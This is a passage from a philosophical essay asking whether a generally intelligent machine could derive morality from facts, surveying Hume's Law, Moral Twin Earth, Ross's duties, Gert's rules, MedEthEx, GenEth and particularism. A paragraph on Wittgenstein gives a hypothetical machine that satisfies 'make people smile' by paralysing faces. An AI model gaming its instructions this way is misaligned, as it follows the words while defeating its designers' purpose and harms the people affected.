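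Russell proves similar theorems for other kinds of conclusion. Premises about the past don't entail conclusions about the future, and premises about particular things don't entail conclusions about all things, except in special cases. Pigden (2025), reviewing *Barriers to Entailment*, concludes that her proof gives no support to the idea that value claims are neither true nor false. We can't deduce truths about tomorrow from truths about yesterday either, and that is no reason to think there are no truths about tomorrow.

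We know a lot about tomorrow that we can't deduce. We expect the sun to rise, for example, because it has risen every morning so far, and that is good evidence. Perhaps the machine could learn about wrongness in a similarly indirect way. But we have seen the sun rise before, whereas the machine has no earlier cases of wrongness to generalize from, only cases that people called wrong.

### Could moral facts be natural facts?

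Chemists discovered that water is H₂O by investigation, not deduction. "This glass contains H₂O" doesn't logically entail "this glass contains water", and someone who understood both sentences could still doubt that one is true whenever the other is. A moral naturalist can hold that wrongness is also some natural property, such as causing more suffering than happiness, and that a machine could discover this by investigation too. Pigden, who is unsympathetic to naturalism, is clear that Hume's Law does not refute it. The law limits which conclusions can be deduced from non-moral premises, whereas naturalism is a claim about what exists. A naturalist can even agree that the statement identifying wrongness with a natural property is itself a moral premise.

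In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued against deriving right and wrong from facts alone. If someone defines goodness as a natural property, such as being pleasant, we can still sensibly ask whether everything pleasant is good, which suggests that "good" doesn't mean "pleasant". Moore concluded that goodness is distinct from all natural properties. But people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though they are the same substance. Moore's argument may show that "good" differs in meaning from any word for a natural property, but goodness could still be a natural property.

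*Mind-Body Meets Metaethics* (Yetter-Chappell and Chappell, 2012) considers whether there is a moral version of a well-known argument about consciousness. In that argument, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new, so perhaps the physical facts weren't all the facts. The untrained machine is like Mary, with moral facts in place of colours. A naturalist can reply in both cases that Mary and the machine may have no new fact to learn, only a new way of thinking about a fact they already know.

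In the comparison with chemistry, however, the chemists already had the word "water" and could point to the stuff in rivers before they began, so they knew what they were trying to identify. The machine would need something similar to fix what "wrong" refers to before it could look for the property.

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, argue that moral words get their meanings from their places in a theory that we more or less share, which they call folk morality. It contains three kinds of clause. Input clauses connect non-moral descriptions with moral ones (killing is typically wrong). Internal role clauses connect moral descriptions with each other (what is best is always permissible). Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour (people who believe they ought to give up meat tend to become vegetarians). Parents teach their children all three when they point out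 examples of bad behaviour, explain what was bad about it, and make clear what they expect to happen next.

To get a definition, Jackson and Pettit write out the whole theory and replace each moral word with a variable. Suppose folk morality had only three clauses: hitting people for fun is wrong; if an act is wrong, one ought not to do it; and people tend not to do what they believe they ought not to do. The definition of "wrong" would then be as follows.

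An act is wrong if and only if there are properties x₁ and x₂ that meet three conditions. Both the act and hitting people for fun have x₁. Everything that has x₁ also has x₂. People tend not to do what they believe has x₂.

No moral word appears after "if and only if". Three clauses are far too few, because being likely to get yourself hurt would fit both variables. Folk morality has to be long enough to exclude such accidents. The general form, for a theory T with n moral terms, is

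y is right if and only if (∃x₁)…(∃xₙ)[y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)],

where xᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness" in T. To be right, in other words, is to have whatever property does the job that folk morality gives to rightness.

If this is true, the untrained machine could write out the theory, since it has the facts about how everybody uses moral words, then replace the moral words with variables and look for the properties that fit. Jackson and Pettit hold that the non-moral facts entail the moral ones a priori, meaning that a thinker who had all the non-moral facts could work out the moral ones by reflection alone. Russell's theorem doesn't exclude this, because her models represent only the logic of "ought" and ignore the rest of its meaning, which is why they let any worlds be the superb ones. The meaning of "bachelor" tells us that a bachelor is unmarried, but formal logic alone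 does not. Jackson and Pettit think the same is true of "wrong", though its meaning is much more complicated.

The hard part is deciding which version of the theory to write out. People contradict each other, and often themselves, so Jackson and Pettit appeal to "mature folk morality", the theory we would converge on after thinking things through. They describe this as dropping attitudes that we rightly realize we should give up. The word "rightly" is worrying because the machine can't simply ignore it. If it only predicts what people will eventually believe, successful brainwashing counts as much as good argument. To exclude brainwashing, it has to identify, in non-moral terms, which changes of mind are improvements, perhaps by requiring that people be consistent and well informed. Jackson and Pettit also admit that there may be several mature theories, in which case, they say, some of our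 moral disagreements would be merely verbal.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons think this last admission points to a fatal problem. Their argument adapts a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Most of us agree with Putnam that when people there say "water", they mean a different substance. If one of them told us that water isn't H₂O, we would not disagree with her.

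*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* presents a version of the thought experiment in which one community applies "good" to whatever maximizes happiness, and another applies it only to choices that a person could will as a universal law. Both communities use the word when they decide what to do, and both resent people who fall short. Suppose a visitor from the first community says that killing one innocent person would be good because it would produce the most happiness, and her host in the second says it wouldn't be. If "good" refers to whatever property regulates its use in each community, each of them may be saying something true about a different property, like two people arguing about whether a bank is a good place to fish when only one of them means a riverbank. But the visitor and her host seem to really disagree.

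Horgan and Timmons first aimed the Moral Twin Earth argument at naturalists who think that moral words get their reference from causal connections with natural properties. In *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009), they extended it to Jackson, whose account implies that the two communities mean different things by their moral words because their input clauses differ. According to Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (2014), the argument is supposed to threaten any naturalist account that gives moral words reasonably definite referents, because any such account will allow the moral facts to vary between worlds where the relevant natural facts are the same.

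Jackson and Pettit answer a closely related worry by saying that every theory of moral language has the same problem. Nobody can guarantee in advance that English speakers mean by "morally good" what Croatian speakers mean by "moralno dobro". Linguists have to find out, and they might find that the phrases differ in meaning. This is fair, but it doesn't remove the objection. Horgan and Timmons have already told us how the two communities use the word, so a linguist has nothing left to discover, and the visitor and her host still seem to disagree.

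If Jackson dropped the input clauses from the definition and kept only what the communities share, which is how they use "good" in reasoning and in deciding what to do, the visitor and her host would mean the same thing by the word. But the machine could then no longer pick out a particular property, because without the input clauses, happiness and universal law both fit the definition.

A better reply is that people can disagree without contradicting each other. If one friend says "let's walk" and the other says "let's take the bus", neither has said anything false, but they disagree because they can't do both together. The visitor and her host may similarly disagree about what to do even though their words refer to different properties. I think this is enough to save naturalism as an account of what moral words mean, but it doesn't help the untrained machine very much. The machine can work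 out that the killing is good in the visitor's sense and not in her host's, but it still has to decide which sense to go by. It grew up in neither community, so it doesn't already have an answer, as a person raised in one of them would.

A machine could therefore work out right and wrong from facts alone only if a strong kind of naturalism is true. Moral properties must be natural properties, and the natural facts must also settle which natural properties count as right or wrong, in the same way for a newcomer as for someone brought up using those words. Jackson's optimistic view that all careful thinkers would converge on one theory would, if true, come close to meeting these conditions, but we don't know that they would converge.

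### Good, ought or a reason

If the facts are not enough, the machine might need to add only one basic normative concept, which it could use to define the others. Philosophers have proposed three main candidates.

Moore's basic moral term was "good", which he considered simple and indefinable, and he defined the right act as the one that produces the most good. In Russell's terms, this amounts to giving the machine a ranking of possible worlds, with the superb ones at the top. But this builds a disputed moral view into the definitions. Some people think they ought to keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. They may be mistaken, but they don't seem to be misusing the word "ought". As Jackson and Pettit mention, critics of utilitarianism have long objected that we are sometimes permitted to do less than the best when the best is very demanding.

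We could start with "ought" instead. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher whose work Moore knew well, thought it too elementary to define. We can easily use it to define permission, since an act is permissible unless we ought to refrain from it. But "ought" by itself doesn't distinguish degrees of wrongness. If all we know about a shove and a stabbing is that nobody ought to do either, we don't know that the stabbing is worse.

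T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts with the idea of a reason, which he explains as a consideration that counts in favour of something. Asked how it counts in favour, he can only answer that it provides a reason. He then explains value in terms of reasons. To call something good is to say that its other properties give us reasons to respond to it in certain ways, such as by choosing or admiring it. We can add that a person ought to do what she has most reason to do.

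I think "a reason" would be the most useful of the three for the untrained machine, because it attaches directly to facts the machine already knows. Slapping the choking man hard on the back is the right thing to do, but the pain still counts against it, which is why we would use a gentler method if there were one. A machine that only had "ought" would record that the slap was right and might have nothing more to say about the pain. The concept of a reason may also be partly familiar to it, because anything with general intelligence treats evidence as counting in favour of beliefs. The machine is already used to something like reasons for believing, and would have to learn that there are reasons for acting too.

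The concepts of good, ought and reason all have uses outside morality. A holiday can be good, a chess player ought to move her bishop, and rain is a reason to take an umbrella. The machine would therefore also have to distinguish a moral reason against the punch from the attacker's reason not to hurt his own hand. Even then, it couldn't work out from the concept of a reason alone whether another person's pain gives it a reason. It would also need a moral belief to take that step, which McGinn's imaginary being took last.

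### The Tortoise and the toddler

We could give the machine the belief that if an act causes someone pain, that is a reason against it. Or we could give it a rule of inference that lets it go straight from "this act causes someone pain" to "there is a reason against this act". A short dialogue by Lewis Carroll shows that the choice matters, even though the two options look like different notations for the same thing.

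Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise accept two statements from a proof in geometry:

(A) If two things are both equal to a third, they are equal to one another.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are both equal to some third thing.

Achilles wants him to accept the conclusion:

(Z) Those two sides are equal to one another.

The Tortoise won't accept Z, because he doesn't yet accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept C. The Tortoise readily does, then asks why he should accept Z. Achilles now needs another statement, (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, with several million more to come.

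Carroll published the dialogue in *Mind* in 1895. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), it drew no responses in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. Achilles' mistake is to keep adding statements. Each time he writes down the rule that should take the Tortoise from the premises to the conclusion, the rule becomes another premise, and the Tortoise still has to draw the conclusion. The Tortoise lacks the disposition to believe Z when he believes A and B.

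The untrained machine differs somewhat from the Tortoise because it has general intelligence, which must include a disposition to draw conclusions. If we tell the machine that pain is a reason against the acts that cause it, the machine will conclude that there is a reason against the punch. That still leaves open what the machine will do with this conclusion.

In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, uses Carroll's regress to answer this question. He invents the word "fuzzle" and imagines a mind that believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling them off is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. The mind infers that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it does nothing more unless it is built to send any act it believes is fuzzle to the part of it that controls movement. Yudkowsky calls this a dynamic, meaning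 a process in the mind rather than a sentence stored there. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to do fuzzle things would not make the mind act. He concludes that a mind must have dynamics from the start, because argument can't move something that has none, such as a rock.

A mind runs a dynamic without having to read it and decide to obey it, just as a ball falls without having to know the law of gravity. So one reader was wrong to object that the mind will need a second dynamic to make it run the first, which would start the regress again. Another reader made a more serious objection, that "fuzzle" as Yudkowsky describes it could apply to anything the mind decides to do, including ordering lunch. A connection to action may be part of what makes a thought moral, but it can't be all of it.

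Yudkowsky's dynamic ends in action, and whether a moral judgement must also motivate the judge to act is a separate question. The machine might judge a punch thrown in ancient Rome, which it can do nothing about. Even then it needs some dispositions. If it judges that the Roman acted wrongly, it should look for a possible excuse, and withdraw the verdict if it learns that his victim was choking. It should also count the same feature against a similar punch today. If it did none of these things, "wrong" would be a label like "fuzzle". The machine already knows that people have these habits, so describing them in more detail would not be enough, and it has to acquire them itself.

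A machine could have a disposition and still have the wrong one, as another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out about starting points in general. We could build one machine that treats other people's pain as a reason against an act, and another that treats only disobedience to its owner as a reason against it. Both could be perfectly logical, but if the owner had ordered the punch, they would reach opposite verdicts on it while agreeing about every non-moral fact. Unless the strong kind of naturalism is true, we have to give the machine a normative starting point, and nothing so far shows which one.

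## Which moral principles would it have to start with, and are principles enough?

If the machine needs a moral belief to start from, the simplest candidate is that pain is a reason against any act that causes it. This counts against the punch, but it counts equally against a dentist's drill, and it doesn't apply to a broken promise that hurts nobody. Some philosophers have looked for a single principle that covers all such cases. Others prefer a short list of principles and accept that these will sometimes conflict.

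### A single principle

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, counting everybody equally. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleague Chris Armen describe Jeremy, a program they built to apply this principle. The user lists the people each possible act would affect. For each person, the user estimates how pleasant the result would be, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each act, and recommends the act with the highest total.

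Suppose the attacker will very likely find the punch somewhat pleasurable, and his victim will very likely find it very displeasurable. The punch scores (1 × 0.8) + (−2 × 0.8) = −0.8. Walking away scores 0 if nobody feels much either way, so Jeremy recommends it. Now suppose two friends are watching who will enjoy the punch as much as the attacker does. The punch then scores (3 × 0.8) − 1.6 = 0.8, and Jeremy recommends it.

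A utilitarian would rightly object that the scale is too crude, because a broken jaw is far more than twice as bad as a moment's amusement is good. But even on a better scale, the amusement of a large enough crowd would outweigh the broken jaw. Anderson and colleagues say that most ethicists reject the theory for this sort of reason, because it can permit violating one person's rights whenever enough other people gain.

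To apply the principle, the machine would need to know what happiness is. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, point out that it could be material wellbeing, physical pleasure, intellectual pleasure or psychological wellbeing, and that the principle doesn't specify which. The untrained machine could predict all four very well, but somebody would still have to tell it which one to add up and whether to include the happiness of dogs.

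Under Immanuel Kant's universal law, we should act only on a maxim that we could will everyone to follow. A maxim is the plan behind an act, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to repay". If everyone followed that plan, nobody would believe such promises, so it would stop working. The machine could test maxims this way without measuring anyone's happiness, but it would first have to find the right maxim. "I will hit anyone who annoys me" is hard to will as a universal law, since other people would then hit me. "I will hit men in green hats who annoy me on a Tuesday" would change almost nothing if everyone followed it. To reject the second version, the machine would have to recognize that the hat and the day play no part in the attacker's reasons.

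Kant also said that we should never treat people merely as means. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) applies this principle and utilitarianism to a runaway train. A track management system can let the train hit five people or divert it towards one worker. The utilitarian system diverts it, because one death is better than five. The Kantian system doesn't, because Rautenbach and Keet think diverting the train would use the worker as a means to save the others. This is doubtful, because the five would be just as safe if the worker weren't there, so the system isn't using him for anything. Two machines could both start with Kant's principle and still make different choices about the train, because they interpret "using someone" differently.

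### Ross's duties and Gert's rules

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross argued that no single principle does justice to our moral thinking. He proposed a list of prima facie duties, meaning duties that we should fulfil unless a stronger one overrides them:

- fidelity (keeping promises and agreements)
- reparation (making up for wrongs we have done)
- gratitude (returning favours)
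- justice (treating people as they deserve)
- beneficence (doing good)
- non-maleficence (not doing harm)
- self-improvement (developing our own abilities)

Fidelity, reparation and gratitude all depend on the past, which Jeremy ignores. If I promised to have dinner with you, I have a reason to turn up even if somebody else would enjoy my company slightly more. The machine would therefore need to know people's histories and to tell a favour from a bribe. Justice requires more, because the machine would need a lot of moral knowledge to work out what people deserve before it could treat them accordingly.

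Ross thought that the duties were self-evident to a mature mind, but that we can never be certain which is strongest in a particular case, so we have to look at the details and judge. Anderson and colleagues complain that this lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing by declaring that the duty supporting it is the strongest.

Bernard Gert, who taught philosophy at Dartmouth, offered a different list in *Common Morality* (2004). It has ten rules: do not kill, do not cause pain, do not disable, do not deprive of freedom, do not deprive of pleasure, do not deceive, keep your promises, do not cheat, obey the law, and do your duty (meaning the duties of a job or role). The first five forbid causing harms that any rational person avoids unless she has a reason not to. Breaking the last five usually leads to such harms.

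Most of Gert's rules are prohibitions. Someone with no job and no promises to keep could obey them all by doing nothing, but Ross would say she was neglecting her duty to help others. Gert thought helping people was good, but he treated it as an ideal to encourage, not a rule we must always obey.

Gert also had a test for exceptions. We describe the violation in terms of its morally relevant features, then ask whether an impartial, rational person could want everyone to know that they may break the rule in such cases. A doctor's lie to spare a patient bad news fails the test, because if everyone knew that doctors may lie for this reason, no patient could be reassured by good news. A lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding passes easily. Gert admitted that impartial people will sometimes give different answers, for instance because they rank the harms differently or disagree about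 whether the rules protect animals.

Gert's list looks easier for the untrained machine to use than Ross's. The machine already has information about what kills or disables people, and it could estimate what would happen if everybody knew that a certain lie was allowed. It would have to acquire the habit of making that estimate impartially and treating the answer as binding.

### Learning when one duty outweighs another

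The Andersons liked Ross's approach but wanted a procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), they introduced W.D., a system based on his duties, in 2004. MedEthEx followed two years later. It handles a single medical dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a healthcare worker has recommended. The worker must decide whether to accept his decision or try again to change his mind.

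The three duties that matter here are non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Respect for autonomy is one of the principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for medical ethics, and is not on Ross's list. A patient's decision is fully autonomous if he understands his situation well enough, nobody is pressuring him, and pain, drugs or irrational fears aren't distorting his judgement.

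MedEthEx scores each option against three moral principles. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although the infection will probably kill him without it. If the health care worker tries again to change his mind, that scores +2 for non-maleficence, because it could prevent severe harm, +2 for beneficence, because it could greatly improve his life, and −1 for autonomy, because it challenges his decision. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for non-maleficence, −2 for beneficence and +2 for autonomy. Ethicists say the worker should accept it, since the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

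Anderson and colleagues trained the program on this case and three others. The table lists the scores in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column gives the scores of the right option minus those of the wrong one.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
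| Medicine that only eases symptoms, false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, denial that he has cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, probably depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

No set of fixed positive weights for the duties gives the right answer in both the antibiotic case and the chemotherapy case when the weighted scores are added up. Let a be the weight of autonomy, and n and b the weights of the other two duties. The antibiotic case requires that 3a be greater than 4(n + b), so autonomy must weigh more than the other two duties together. The chemotherapy case requires that 2(n + b) be greater than 2a, so autonomy must weigh less than they do together.

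The Andersons instead used inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Each case provides a correct example, in which one option is better than another, and an incorrect example, in which the options are swapped. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes how a later program searches. The program starts with a rule under which every option counts as better than every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule excludes all the swapped examples. If the rule then excludes a correct example too, the program adds another clause to cover it.

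For MedEthEx the result was four clauses. Let N, B and A be the differences between two options on non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. If we leave out conditions that are always true, one option is better than the other if at least one of these holds:

- A ≥ 3
- N ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
- N ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
- B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

For the man who denies that he has cancer, the differences in favour of trying again are 2, 2 and −2. N is at least 1 and A is at least −2, so trying again is better. The differences in favour of accepting his refusal are −2, −2 and 2, which satisfy none of the clauses.

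The learned principle is that a healthcare worker should try again to change a patient's mind if his decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow him any harm or deprive him of a large improvement in his life. If the decision is fully autonomous, she should accept it, no matter how much he would be harmed or how much benefit he would lose.

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because the harm can be absent, moderate or severe, the lost benefit can be absent, moderate or large, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not. The principle gave the right answer in all 14 cases that the program hadn't seen. This is less impressive than it sounds, because we can work out 12 of those answers from the training cases by common sense. For example, if we should accept an autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, we should accept one that will do him less harm.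 In the other two cases, a refusal that isn't fully autonomous risks moderate or severe harm but wouldn't deprive the patient of any benefit. The training cases had shown that harm and lost benefit together justify trying again, but not that harm alone does. The program generalised to harm alone because its search favours clauses with few conditions.

Whoever set the scores had already done much of the moral thinking. The man with religious objections gets full marks for autonomy, while the man who believed a rumour doesn't. A doctor who considers the religion false might think both men have been misinformed. To score them differently, someone has to decide that a long-held faith is part of who a person is and that a rumour isn't. MedEthEx asks its users questions to help them score, but the knowledge behind those questions also comes from ethicists.

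GenEth, the later program, starts without a list of duties and builds one in conversation with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson illustrate it with a car that may take control from its driver. Suppose the ethicist says that the car should take over from a man who is speeding, but not from a woman who is driving just as fast. If GenEth only has scores for speed and for the driver's autonomy, it cannot distinguish the two cases and reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then change one of the verdicts or name a difference between the cases. If the difference is that the woman is taking a passenger to hospital, GenEth adds the prevention of harm to its list of features and continues.

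This is a sensible way to find what a list has left out. But GenEth only detects that two verdicts conflict, and the ethicist has to recognize that the hospital matters. The untrained machine would have information about the hospital and thousands of other facts about the journey, including the colour of the passenger's clothes. It would need a way to identify which of these facts could justify a different verdict.

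The Andersons evaluate GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which the program passes if it performs as an expert in ethics would. In one such test, ethicists agreed with its answers 123 times out of 140. That is good evidence of moral performance, but to judge competence we would also want to know who decided which features to score.

### What psychologists think morality is about

The Andersons took their duties from philosophers. Psychologists have instead studied which acts people condemn and tried to work out what those acts have in common.

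Kurt Gray thinks that all immoral acts seem to involve harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Chelsea Schein and Gray argue that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. A punch fits the template perfectly. Acts that fit it less well, such as cheating in an exam, seem less wrong. If Gray is right, we might give an untrained machine this one template and let it work out the rest.

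Jonathan Haidt thinks that harm is only part of morality. With Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, he told 360 people in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with a national flag (1993). Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, judged them morally wrong, and their emotional reactions predicted their verdicts better than their views about harm did. Haidt and his colleagues later proposed that morality has at least five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Their evidence includes large questionnaire studies in which American liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives weighted all five more evenly.

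Gray replies that people see victims even in acts that look harmless to researchers. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward reported five studies in which supposedly victimless wrongs made people think of harm and suffering. This supports the template as a description of how people judge, but makes it less useful to the machine. If people can see a nation as the victim when someone dirties its flag, the machine can't find victims by looking for injuries. It has to learn what people count as harm, which they disagree about.

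The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry traces morality to cooperation. He lists seven kinds of behaviour that help people live together: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property. With Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019), he searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for passages that called any of these good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where people admired open theft as a sign of courage.

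Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, also explains morality by its function, which is to let otherwise selfish individuals enjoy the benefits of living together. He compares moral thoughts to vehicles such as motorcycles and sailboats, which work quite differently but all carry people around. Greene finds nothing in the brain that deals only with morality. People seem to judge a punch with the same mechanisms they use to work out who did what to whom, or to weigh risk against reward.

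This suggests that the untrained machine, if it has general intelligence, may not need a special moral faculty. But one of the general mechanisms Greene describes represents how valuable the available options are. People use it for everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch, and nobody has yet given the untrained machine anything like it.

None of these theories alone could settle what the machine should start with, because they describe what people think, and that doesn't establish what people ought to think. Curry found that people widely admire deference to superiors, but a designer could reasonably hesitate to build a machine that admires it. Greene mentions that an android who thought about morality as humans do would care less about people's intentions when their acts were disgusting. This looks more like a human weakness than something to copy. To decide which parts of human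 morality to leave out, we need a moral standard, and the psychologists don't claim to provide one.

The findings are still useful as a check. If we gave the machine only a rule against harm when most people also care about loyalty and fair shares, we should ask whether we left something out. A machine that will operate among people also has to understand what upsets them about the flag, even if it concludes that nobody was harmed.

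### Could anyone write morality down?

Particularists think that no list of principles could be adequate. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a feature which counts in favour of one act can count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I no longer have any reason to return it to you.

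Badea and Artus cite an older case, from Plato's *Republic*. A friend lends you a knife, then turns up in a rage and demands it back so that he can kill someone. Ross could say that you still have a duty to return the knife, but that your duty to prevent harm is stronger. Dancy's claim about the book is more radical, because he thinks the reason to return it has disappeared. Pleasure can also stop being a reason in favour of an act. Jeremy counted the two friends' enjoyment in favour of the punch, but many of us would say it makes the scene worse.

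Badea and Artus take a more general worry from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A clever enough machine can therefore always find an interpretation that fits the words but appals the people who wrote them. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles. Badea and Artus compare this to the "flying wedge" in American football, in which a whole team linked arms in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade it until the authorities banned it for being dangerous and dull. The rules had never said that football should be skilful or interesting. Adding a rule that players must interpret the other rules artistically would not help, because they would have to interpret that rule too.

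A thinker at some point has to apply a rule without consulting another one, as in Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The untrained machine knows a great deal about what people mean, so it would be unlikely to mistake paralysed faces for happiness, and it could predict that we would be horrified. The remaining problem is getting it to follow our purpose and not just our words.

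Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the idea that morality can't be codified to argue against autonomous weapons. According to the blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they were dissatisfied with existing objections partly because these were contingent. For example, the objection that today's weapons can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians wouldn't apply to better weapons. They wanted an argument that would still hold as the technology improved. They argued that nobody could write down moral rules that a person with no moral sense could apply correctly in every situation. The laws of war, for instance, forbid attacks that cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage, but no formula determines how much is excessive, so a commander has to judge. Since computers can only follow rules that somebody has written down, they concluded that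 computers can't make moral judgements.

One reply is that principles can include their exceptions. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a reason can depend on context and still follow a principle. For example, pleasure could count in favour of an act unless it is pleasure at somebody's suffering. A particularist will answer that the exceptions never end. But Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith point out in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that we learned the word "right" from a limited number of examples and can now apply it to new ones. We could not have learned to do this if right acts had nothing in common that a mind could detect. They may have something in common that is too complicated for anyone to state.

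That possibility also weakens the claim about computers. A face-recognition program runs on code, but it learns to recognize a particular person from photographs, without anyone writing a rule for it. A machine might learn a moral pattern in a similar way, even if no philosopher could turn the pattern into principles. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser further argued that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be acting for the right reasons. That objection is about what goes on inside the machine, and it would remain even if morality could be perfectly codified.

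The Andersons give a more practical reply in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), where they say it is unfair to reject machine ethics because of a few extreme dilemmas about which even ethicists disagree. Most ethical choices are not about life and death. Their elder-care robot has to weigh things like keeping its commitments, respecting a person's wishes and, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) mentions, staying ready for duty. This is a good defence of building the robot, but it doesn't answer the particularist, who can agree that a few principles work well in a nursing home, where people have already decided which features matter.

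Particularism therefore gives us no strong reason to think that a machine can't judge morally, though it does give us reason to doubt that Ross's list would be enough. The machine would also need to notice when a familiar consideration has lost its force, and when something that isn't on the list has become important.

### Right answers without understanding

Alison Hills, whose account of moral understanding Semler borrowed, would say that a machine with principles that never failed might still lack that understanding. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

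Hills thinks that being told the reason might not be enough either. The friend could add that it is wrong because animals suffer, and Eleanor could repeat this without understanding it. She would understand the reason only if she could use it herself, for example to work out what it implies about wearing leather or eating an animal that died of old age.

We can imagine a nurse in the same position, who carries MedEthEx's principle on a card. When a patient refuses chemotherapy because he can't believe that he has cancer, she looks at the card, sees that his decision isn't fully autonomous and that he will come to some harm, and talks to him again. She has done the right thing, but if he asks why she won't leave him alone, she can only show him the card. That evening her brother turns down a job he has always wanted because somebody has falsely told him that the firm is about to close. It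 doesn't occur to her that she has the same kind of reason to speak to him, because he isn't a patient and there is nothing about jobs on the card.

GenEth explains its choices slightly better than the nurse does. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, it can report how two options compared on each feature and cite the principle that decided between them. This explains its choice, but GenEth could not explain why autonomy should matter at all, because autonomy is only one of the numbers it compares. If we swapped the labels "autonomy" and "harm" throughout its records, it would make the same choices.

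The untrained machine would not be so limited. It knows what illness, fear and false rumours do to people, so if we taught it the principle about patients, it could probably see that the brother's case was similar. It could explain the principle in its own words and apply it to jobs, marriages and wars. By Hills's standard it would understand a good deal, using general intelligence and a few moral beliefs. But if we asked why it matters whether people make their own decisions, it might only be able to say that this was one of the beliefs we gave it. Many people would struggle with that question too, but they would usually mind if someone else made their decisions.

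## What must it know about actions and other minds?

Suppose we give the untrained machine one of Gert's rules, "do not cause pain", and let it watch the punch again. Like Asimov's laws, the rule doesn't supply the abilities the machine would need to follow it. The machine must pick out an act from a continuous stream of movement, work out that the fist, not the kerb, broke the jaw, and estimate how much worse off the victim is. It also has to know what the attacker was trying to do and what else he could have done.

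People's verdicts depend on many such features. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) lists seven that psychologists have found, including whether the agent knew what would happen, whether the harm was inevitable, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. A list doesn't explain how people identify these features in a story or how the features combine into a verdict, but the legal scholar John Mikhail has tried to explain both.

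### Mikhail's moral grammar

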